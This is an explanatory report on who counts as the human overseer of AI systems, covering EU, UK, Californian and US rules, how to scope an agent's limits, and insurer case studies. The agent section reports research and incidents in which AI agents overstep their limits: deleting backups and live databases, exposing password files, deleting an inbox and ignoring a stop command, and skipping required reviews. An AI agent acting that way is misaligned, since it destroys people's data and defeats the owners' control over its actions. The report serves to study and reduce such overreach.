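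The Act lets the deployer choose the overseer, but Article 26 describes the qualities that person needs. McClune's opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) is therefore slightly unfair to complain that nobody says exactly who this person is. Companies may not be checking for those qualities, however. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that's enough. A chart can show who the recruiter reports to, but not whether anyone has trained her or would back her if she overruled the software.

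Much AI-assisted design and operations work falls outside these articles. If an AI system wrote the code for the infusion pump's screen but no AI runs inside the pump, the finished screen is ordinary software. Medical device law still applies to the pump, but Article 14 doesn't govern how the developer reviewed the code. The bank's agent, which deletes old backups, is probably not a high-risk system either.

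### Standards and guidance still in draft

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal), regulators presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates the first such standard to 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard covers the provider's quality management under Article 17 but gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

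A European standard on human oversight exists only as a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it in August as the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and what to do when it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. These subjects fit the recruiter's case. The overload clause could determine whether 200 approvals a day is too many, or it could only require someone to consider the question. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may have less influence on an employer who sets the pace of work.

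The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A person who approves every ordinary decision in advance, as the recruiter does, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though separate clauses on biometric identification cover preventing the release of unreviewed results. Another draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), is for an ISO document on human oversight of AI systems and was open for comments until February 2026.

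The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the obligations of those systems' providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidance as a draft in mid-November.

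Inspectors will also need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. The recruiter would pass a checklist because she has been trained and has an override button. An experimenter might instead slip some plainly wrong recommendations into her queue and count how many she caught. She would probably not do well on that test, since she spends only 20 seconds on each recommendation.

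### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, addressed automated decisions several years before the AI Act. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing the chance of a job should normally qualify. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

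Article 22 applies only to solely automated processing, but European data protection regulators said in guidelines that predate the AI Act that an organisation can't avoid it by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter has the authority, but she reads only a score and a summary, so her review plausibly fails on the regulators' reading. The guidelines don't bind a court, however, and under the literal reading that the regulators rejected, the article stops applying as soon as she clicks.

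The Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to rely on a token reviewer in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to explain its data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

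In December 2023 the Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people would have a gap in their protection, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender that made the decision usually couldn't explain the score.

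This reasoning could apply to the supermarket chain, particularly if an outside vendor calculates the scores. If the recruiter follows nearly every score, a court might treat the score as the decision, and her approval would then come too late to count. The Court didn't set a percentage for "draws strongly". The recruiter handles 200 recommendations a day, or 4,000 in 20 working days. The chain would struggle to argue that she made the decisions if records showed she had changed three of them, but its case would be much stronger if she had changed 400.

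Even if the arrangement doesn't count as human involvement, the chain may still be within the law under one of the exceptions. It would have to show that the exception applies and provide the safeguards that go with it.

Article 22 itself could also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among the member states dropped that change. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but it isn't law.

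### A human in the decision or an effective overseer

Baum and Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that Article 22 and Article 14 call for different kinds of human involvement. They define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce an effective decision, and compare this person to a gate. They compare a human on the loop to a switch, since the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. On the ten-level scale of automation, the division falls between level 5, where the human approves a decision, and level 6, where the human can veto it.

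Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. But a person who must click "approve" on each decision and does so without thinking provides no useful oversight, even though the process can't proceed without them. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Baum and Laux take this to mean a person on the loop who has been systematically prepared to monitor the system and is able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a good overseer who doesn't approve individual decisions may protect people better than someone who approves each one perfunctorily.

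On this account, acting as a gate 200 times a day doesn't make the recruiter an overseer. The chain's real overseer might be a colleague who never approves an application but studies the results each week, notices that the software rejects far more people with career breaks, and can have it switched off. This weekly review could protect future applicants, but it would come too late to prevent the rejections already sent.

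Baum and Laux accept that one person can do both jobs, but think this creates a conflict because she would be supervising a process she takes part in. If an organisation has nobody else for the frontline role, they suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. They also suggest that the system flag cases where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

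The wording of the two articles seems to me to support the distinction between being present and being effective, but an "effective overseer" and a "person outside the decision" are not the same under the AI Act itself.

Article 14(5) forbids any action on a match until two people have confirmed it, so either of them can block it. The clause on automation bias refers specifically to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. The Act therefore seems to count some people in the loop as overseers, provided they are equipped for the job. This doesn't refute Baum and Laux's scheme, since they say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's own terms, but it limits how far the scheme can guide compliance. The regulators' guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling make Article 22 of the GDPR stricter in practice than its wording suggests.

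### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new law, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as the chain's software does. Ministers can make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

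The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying recommendations isn't enough. The statute alone doesn't settle the recruiter's case, but she would probably not meet the guidance, because she can't consider a whole application in 20 seconds.

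The British Act is less strict than EU law about decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It allows most of them, as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

If the chain admits that the recruiter's approval isn't meaningful, it owes rejected applicants a way to get a person to look at their case. It can avoid these particular safeguards by insisting that her approval is meaningful, so an applicant may well be better off with the admission.

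### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has written a definition that is much easier to check. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 2027. A technology doesn't substantially replace human decision-making if there is human involvement, for which the reviewer must:

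- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The recruiter's training may have taught her to interpret the score, and she has the authority to change the result. But she almost certainly doesn't review the other relevant information, since everything she reads comes from the system. Her routine fails this text more clearly than any of the others. An investigator could establish this by asking how often she opens an application, even without a rule about how many seconds a review must take. The chain would then have to notify applicants before using the technology, explain its use to those who ask and, in some circumstances, let them opt out.

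The definition still wouldn't satisfy Green, who objected that people can't reliably do what oversight policies require. A recruiter could spend an hour on each application, meet all three conditions and still miss most of the system's mistakes. The conditions don't require the business to measure how many mistakes the recruiter misses.

In September 2026 California also enacted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. If the chain used the same routine for dismissals, a manager's 20-second approval would mean that AI hadn't literally acted alone. This raises the question of whether a manager's approval should be enough, the same problem that the word "solely" created in Europe.

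### The NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It calls on organisations to have policies that "define and differentiate" the roles and responsibilities of people who work with or oversee AI systems. It also calls on organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes.

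This advice addresses the weakness of "human in the loop" well, because it makes an organisation distinguish the recruiter who approves a recommendation from the colleague who watches for patterns. The organisation still decides what each role involves. The chain could plausibly define a recruiter's role by documenting that she approves 200 recommendations a day at 20 seconds each, though it would do less well on assessment if nobody had checked whether 20 seconds was enough. The framework carries no penalty of its own.

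### Intent, model choice and release

Most of these rules concern a person who handles the system's output or watches it run. Other people made decisions that mattered more. They decided that the software should look for applicants likely to stay for two years, chose this vendor's model over its competitors, and judged it ready to use on real applicants. None of the texts specifies who is accountable for any of these decisions.

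Some laws and standards partly address who is responsible for choosing and releasing a model. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but the provider decides who has which responsibility. The NIST framework calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and for the organisation to determine whether development or deployment should proceed, but it doesn't specify who makes that determination. Guidance on model risk for banks and the engineering profession's rules on "responsible charge" cover model choice and release in more detail, within their own fields.

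The EU has been more specific about roles in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers systemic risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who sign the code must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

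Even this code divides up risk management, and a company could follow it without naming who set a product's purpose. It also doesn't apply to a supermarket that only uses a hiring tool. If the tool turns out to have rejected nearly everyone over fifty, the supermarket can look up who approved each rejection but may have no record of who decided what the tool should look for.

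## Setting the intent and the limits of the work

Setting intent is the first of the five tasks. The person responsible for it decides what the AI is to achieve, what it must not do, what it may access or change, and when it must ask a person. Deciding what a hiring tool should look for is part of this task. The other four tasks depend on these decisions, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a plan is for can't tell whether it is wrong.

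OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses the term "scope of autonomy" for the limits on an agent's work: which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI wants developers to record the scope in a form that software can check, and every scope must include a time after which the agent stops. These are good items to include, but a manager also needs an order in which to decide them and a rule about who may change them later.

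### Rewriting a loose instruction

One workable procedure has six steps:

1. Goal: state the result, and how someone will know that the agent has achieved it.
2. Constraints: state what must stay true while the agent works.
3. Forbidden actions: list what the agent must not do, even if it would help to achieve the goal.
4. Access rights: give the agent's account only the access that the job requires.
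5. Stopping conditions: state when the agent must stop and ask.
6. Owner of changes: name the person who may alter any of this.

Access comes fourth because a team cannot work out what access a job requires until it has decided what the job is. A team that starts with the access the agent already has will be tempted to leave it unchanged.

Suppose the bank's shift supervisor sees a warning that a disk is filling up and types: "The payments server is almost out of space. Clean it up." A usable version would be:

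> Goal: Bring disk use on the payments server below 80%.
>
> Constraints: Customers must be able to make payments throughout.
>
> Forbidden actions: Do not delete, move or compress backups, customer records or audit logs. Do not restart the server.
>
> Access rights: You can read disk-usage figures for the whole server. You can delete files only in the temporary-reports folder.
>
> Stopping conditions: Stop and phone the engineer on call if emptying that folder does not free enough space, if any payment fails, or after 20 minutes.
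>
> Owner of changes: Only the platform team's duty lead may widen these limits. The engineer on call may stop the work at any time.

The supervisor only has to write the goal at three in the morning, because the rest isn't specific to that night. The platform team can write the rest in advance, when it has time to find out which folders hold the only copy of something.

With limits this tight, payments will stop if the disk fills up before the duty lead answers the phone. The bank might reasonably accept that risk, since it can restart payments but can't recreate lost records. However, somebody has to make that choice deliberately.

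### What someone meant, wrote and permitted

The supervisor meant that the agent should remove files nobody needs, but the written instruction was only "clean it up". The agent's account may have had permission to delete anything on the server. If so, the bank could lose its old backups even though the agent followed the instruction and stayed within its permissions.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what coding agents do with harmless requests that leave some limits unstated. An agent counted as overeager if it changed something, or read something sensitive, that the request didn't authorise even implicitly. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup.

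The researchers also tested whether writing the limits down helps. They ran the agent product Claude Code on 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had consented to, and changed nothing else. Depending on the model, 15.8% to 21.1% of runs were overeager without the statement, compared with 0% to 3.9% with it. But the researchers had chosen these scenarios by hand. In a larger and more varied set, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points for the one model they checked. Stating the limits is therefore worthwhile, but it may prevent only a small part of the overreach.

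The choice of product made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, under permissive settings, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products also differ in other ways. The OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out and doesn't show how often a real user would have approved the model's request to continue.

A clear written rule can also fail because nothing enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a milder failure from a test of 11 file changes, in which Claude Code made two changes without the review its instruction file required. The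 researchers' own agent, which checks proposed actions with software outside the model, paused for all four changes that needed review and for two that didn't. The test was very small and used invented developers and another AI model as the judge.

Qu and colleagues cite two accidents in which agents had destructive access to live data. In 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding platform, destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. Broader access than anyone expected also contributed to an outage at Amazon.

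Sometimes the instructions don't mention the dangerous action. *SNARE* (2026) describes a request to move an old database to a new format. All four agents tested opened a file of live passwords and exposed them, though they could have done the job without reading it. About one in five harmless tasks in that study led to some unauthorised action. The researchers designed their scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

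An audit that only compares the written rules with the permissions can miss a mistake in the rules themselves. Suppose the bank's rule lets the agent delete anything older than 90 days, and its account has exactly that permission. The audit finds no mismatch, but the agent deletes last year's tax records, which nobody meant to include. Someone who knows what the files are for also has to read the rule.

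Enforcing a plain rule is also harder than it sounds. To enforce "never delete anything", software has to recognise which of an agent's tools can delete things. Yan built a system in which a language model did this from the tools' descriptions. In simulations of a "never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, found few that combined precisely defined rules and reliable enforcement with little effort for the user. The bank would probably be safer giving the agent an account that can't open the backup folder than relying on software to interpret a rule about backups.

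### An experiment on rules written in advance

Yan also tested whether ordinary people are better protected if they set an agent's limits beforehand. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. It sorted their email and calendar, arranged their ride to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

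One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group began by setting four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, participants chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside the four rules and ran automatically.

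| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with AI review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

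The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. They were then prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133, or about 67%. People who were asked to approve every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

Those two rates aren't quite comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, which left the more permissive people in the count. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in the group with rules, whether or not they led to a prompt. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

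The study has several other limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they couldn't lose their own money or data. The groups differed in more than who wrote the rules, so the experiment compares whole designs. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. The gap between that group and the group that approved every action was slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25 points, but that sample had only 16 rule-writers.

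"Overreach" also means only that an action went beyond the assigned task. In the group that approved everything, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. Reading private messages is more worrying, and about 35% of that group allowed it, compared with 74% of the rule-writers who received a prompt.

### Does this count against giving people the task?

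The experiment suggests that a settings page is not enough to make people protect themselves. The choices were in plain language, and participants could say "never". Yet rule-writers approved some actions that they had earlier ruled out. Among the overreach actions that reached them as prompts, 56 were of a kind that the same person had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of these.

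But the researcher had already set the goal of the work. Participants set only standing permissions, for a day they hadn't seen, and the categories were crude. "Spend money" covered both the necessary ride and the unnecessary lounge pass, so "never" would have blocked both. A rule that allowed only one airport ride, for up to $40, would have permitted the ride and blocked the pass, but the page didn't offer rules that specific. The bank's platform team can write them, and it knows what its servers hold.

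A default of "never" for using private information would have helped a lot. Both actions that used private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate actions, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had chosen it and otherwise behaved the same, their group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%. That is about as much as the group with AI review blocked, but less than the group that approved everything.

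So the result is evidence against leaving people to write broad rules unaided and against treating "ask first" as a limit, but not against having a person decide what the work is for. It also doesn't show that people would do well with help, because nobody in the study had any. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would send back to them, and turning repeated approvals into narrower rules that they can confirm, both of which seem worth testing.

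### Long specifications or frequent check-ins

Some software teams have gone much further in writing down their intent. In specification-driven development, people and agents write a document that describes what the software should do, and the agent builds from it. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) distinguishes three levels of rigour. A "spec-first" team writes the specification before the code and may then abandon it. A "spec-anchored" team keeps it up to date with the code. A "spec-as-source" team edits only the specification and has tools generate the code.

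The alternative is to give the agent a short instruction, review its work and correct it. This is quick, but *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that requirements end up scattered across many prompts, which makes it hard to check whether they are complete or consistent. The framework recommends 40 practices for writing specifications and plans, so writing them well evidently takes skill.

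*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on online discussions, 266 public software projects and interviews with 21 practitioners. Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. If that is the main benefit, having to think the goal through may matter more than the document itself.

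The drawbacks were easier to see. One team reported online that using specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and it couldn't prove that the code was any better. Specifications also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues describe a specification that says a user's session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60, it has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 and nobody edits the document, the document is wrong. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to say which number was meant.

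People often don't write the specification, or even read all of it, which is a bigger worry for anyone assigning the human role. Agents drafted most of the specifications in the interviews, and most of the practitioners who used the method without building tools for it read them only in part or had other agents review them. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, agents committed every specification in six projects, and one student's whole request was "you can write the spec". Only 12% of the specifications changed after work on the code began. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can spread to all three without causing any test to fail.

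Engineers seem to want something in between. Of the 21 experienced users Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 participants in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. These preferences may not show how well oversight works, since participants in Yan's experiment felt in control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least overreach. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything.

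Short instructions with check-ins at milestones suit work that is easy to undo and whose purpose is still unclear, such as a first sketch of the infusion pump's screen. When an agent works on a live system or with other people's data, the limits should be written down and enforced before it starts. They don't need to be a long specification. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that there is no time to write one during an urgent repair, which is a good reason to prepare the limits beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet, even if agents produce everything else. If an agent can do damage, people should also write or approve the list of forbidden actions.

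### When client, designer and operator differ

Suppose the bank buys its agent from a software vendor and pays a contractor to run its servers at night. The bank is the client, the vendor is the designer and the contractor's engineer is the operator. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability must rest with at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does. At first, none of the three may have both. The bank knows which records it must not lose, but perhaps not what the agent can reach. The vendor knows the agent's controls, but not what is in the folders. The engineer can see a problem when it occurs at night, but has no authority to decide what the bank can do without.

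A named employee of the client is usually the best person to set the limits, because the client bears the consequences. This employee needs the authority to keep the agent switched off until the vendor has explained what the agent can access and the contractor has confirmed how the account is set up. The vendor should supply controls that enforce the limits. The contractor's engineer should be able to tighten the limits or stop the work, but not to loosen the limits alone. If a bank lets the vendor set the limits because nobody at the bank understands the agent, the vendor decides how much risk the bank takes with its records.

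The holder also has to make sure that the limits are set where they will take effect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build products on its models, and from users. Developers generally outrank users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, and it continues to do so even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions. If the bank's staff count as users, the model could follow the vendor's instructions over a limit that staff type into the chat. The bank should therefore have its limits built into the vendor's instructions or, better still, into the account's permissions.

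In design work, the person who types the request may be the wrong person to set some limits. An infusion pump's product manager, for example, can decide that the screen should be quick to use, but someone with clinical authority has to set the maximum dose. The developer can then tell both of them whether the screen enforces that maximum.

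## Protecting the people the system affects

An AI system can stay within every limit its owner set and still hurt people who had no say in those limits. The second of the five tasks, protecting users, means protecting these people, who often don't use the system themselves. For example, an applicant can lose a job because of hiring software that a recruiter uses.

Protecting people is also a different task from checking outputs. A reviewer can correctly confirm that an output follows from the rules and the data without noticing that a rule hurts people. Suppose an insurer pays for a blood test only if the patient already has a diagnosis that justifies it. A man takes the test to find out what is wrong with him. The software flags his claim, and the reviewer confirms that the diagnosis is missing. The reviewer has followed the procedure, but the man must pay for a test he needed. Someone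 responsible for protecting patients would have asked how a wrong refusal would harm him and whether anyone could correct it in time.

### A procedure in four steps

The first step is to list who can be harmed and how, including people who never use the system. The list should record how quickly each harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. An insurer might list a patient who pays a $350 bill that the insurer owed, and a patient who leaves a nursing home before she can walk to the toilet. The insurer can refund the first patient, but it can't undo the injury if the second falls and breaks her hip.

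Next, the company sets thresholds for stopping the system, such as a certain number of wrong refusals or a single serious injury. It should choose them before launch, because afterwards the savings will give it a reason to keep the system running. It also has to decide what happens while the system is off. For example, an insurer could go back to paying the claims.

The third step is to let people appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. That person needs the whole record, the power to order payment, and no stake in the refusal. The appeal has to finish before the harm becomes permanent. If it can't, the decision shouldn't take effect until the appeal is over.

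Finally, the company names who receives complaints and who may halt the system. An appeal corrects only one case, so protecting the people whose cases come next may require a halt. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, similarly argues that someone must have the power to suspend a deployment and must accept responsibility when things go wrong. If the person who receives complaints cannot halt the system, the company needs a reliable way to pass the complaints to someone who can.

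### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and treatments that the American health insurer Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna applies it, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Software compares a claim with the list. If the test and the diagnosis don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Medical directors sign the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

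According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, including 121,000 refused by one doctor. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was incorrect that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. It also said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't keep anyone from getting care because they happen after treatment. In a statement broadcast on OPB, Cigna added that the process gives medical directors time for more complex reviews, and that a refusal shouldn't cost patients extra if they use in-network providers.

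The human in the loop was the medical director. Former employees say this doctor saw no patient records and used no medical judgement, although each refusal carried the doctor's signature.

ProPublica's account of Cigna describes nobody whose job was to consider the risk to patients. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law on employers' health plans requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible, which would be difficult for doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output. But Cigna's monthly scorecard counted how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared. Cigna did consider its own legal risk, according to a former executive, who said that some colleagues had doubted whether such fast refusals were legal and that the company's lawyers approved the idea.

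Cigna did foresee some harm. In 2014 it was paying for a nerve test in every case without review, and was considering adding the test to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. It also predicted "a negative customer experience" and possibly higher costs for patients. Cigna added the test. It had done part of the first step, but it weighed the harm against a saving and, as far as the reporting shows, set no limit on the harm it would accept.

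Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary.

Van Terheyden won because he eventually reached someone who had the record, didn't work for Cigna and could overrule it. Few patients get that far. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, and at that rate about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have gone unchallenged. Many of those may have been correct, and one reversal doesn't show how many were wrong. The former executive who developed the system said it identified claims for unneeded or even harmful care,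 which Cigna had a right to refuse.

Two Cigna members later sued in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

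nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans through which many older and disabled Americans receive their Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020.

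In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days earlier, a medical director at naviHealth had cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage.

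More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had used up her life savings. The judge's finding concerns one patient of another insurer, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. It shows that a doctor in the loop could use the estimate as a reason to end coverage, but not how often that happened.

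The allegations against UnitedHealth concern its later use of the estimates. Ross and Herman report that internal documents set a target for case managers, the staff who followed patients through their stays. In 2022 they had to keep stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Under the 1% target, if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total.

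UnitedHealth said it didn't apply the target to any individual patient's care and didn't judge employees by it in isolation. But a group target can still put pressure on decisions about individuals. If one of the ten patients needed five extra days, the case manager would miss the target unless the others left a total of four days early. Former employees said missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

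UnitedHealth replies that physicians make the decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two humans in the loop, a care coordinator and a medical director. The care coordinator (the case manager in STAT's reports) is usually a nurse or therapist who deals directly with the patient and the nursing home. Coordinators may approve more care but may not refuse it, and they refer doubtful cases to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are physicians, may refuse care, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's discharge and to help set the dates of their reviews.

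On paper, this arrangement protects patients fairly well, because the coordinator, who knows the patient, can approve care and only a physician can deny it. But former employees said that coordinators had to ask for longer stays and that physicians refused most of these requests. In 2021 coordinators complained that naviHealth had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, the coordinators could see what the patients needed but couldn't get it paid for, while a physician who could have approved payment hadn't looked closely. The company said that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

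The coordinators came closest to being responsible for the patient's interest, because their job included helping patients and families plan a safe discharge. But the reported target gave them a reason to keep stays short. Lynch said she had realised that "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company". The 2021 complaints don't seem to have reached anyone who could halt the practice, since a senior clinical manager later said the company wasn't aware of them.

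Even if physicians made every refusal, the estimate could still have mattered. If it helps set the date of a review, it affects when a physician first considers ending payment. For example, a patient whose first review falls on day 30 won't lose her coverage on day 17.

### The litigation against UnitedHealth

The family of Gene Lokken, a patient who had died, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% targets to limit employees' freedom to depart from the tool's prediction. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care.

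In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that the company broke this promise. A statement about who is in the loop can therefore be enforceable if it appears in a contract. But it may not protect patients much, since UnitedHealth could presumably keep the promise even if its physicians made bad decisions.

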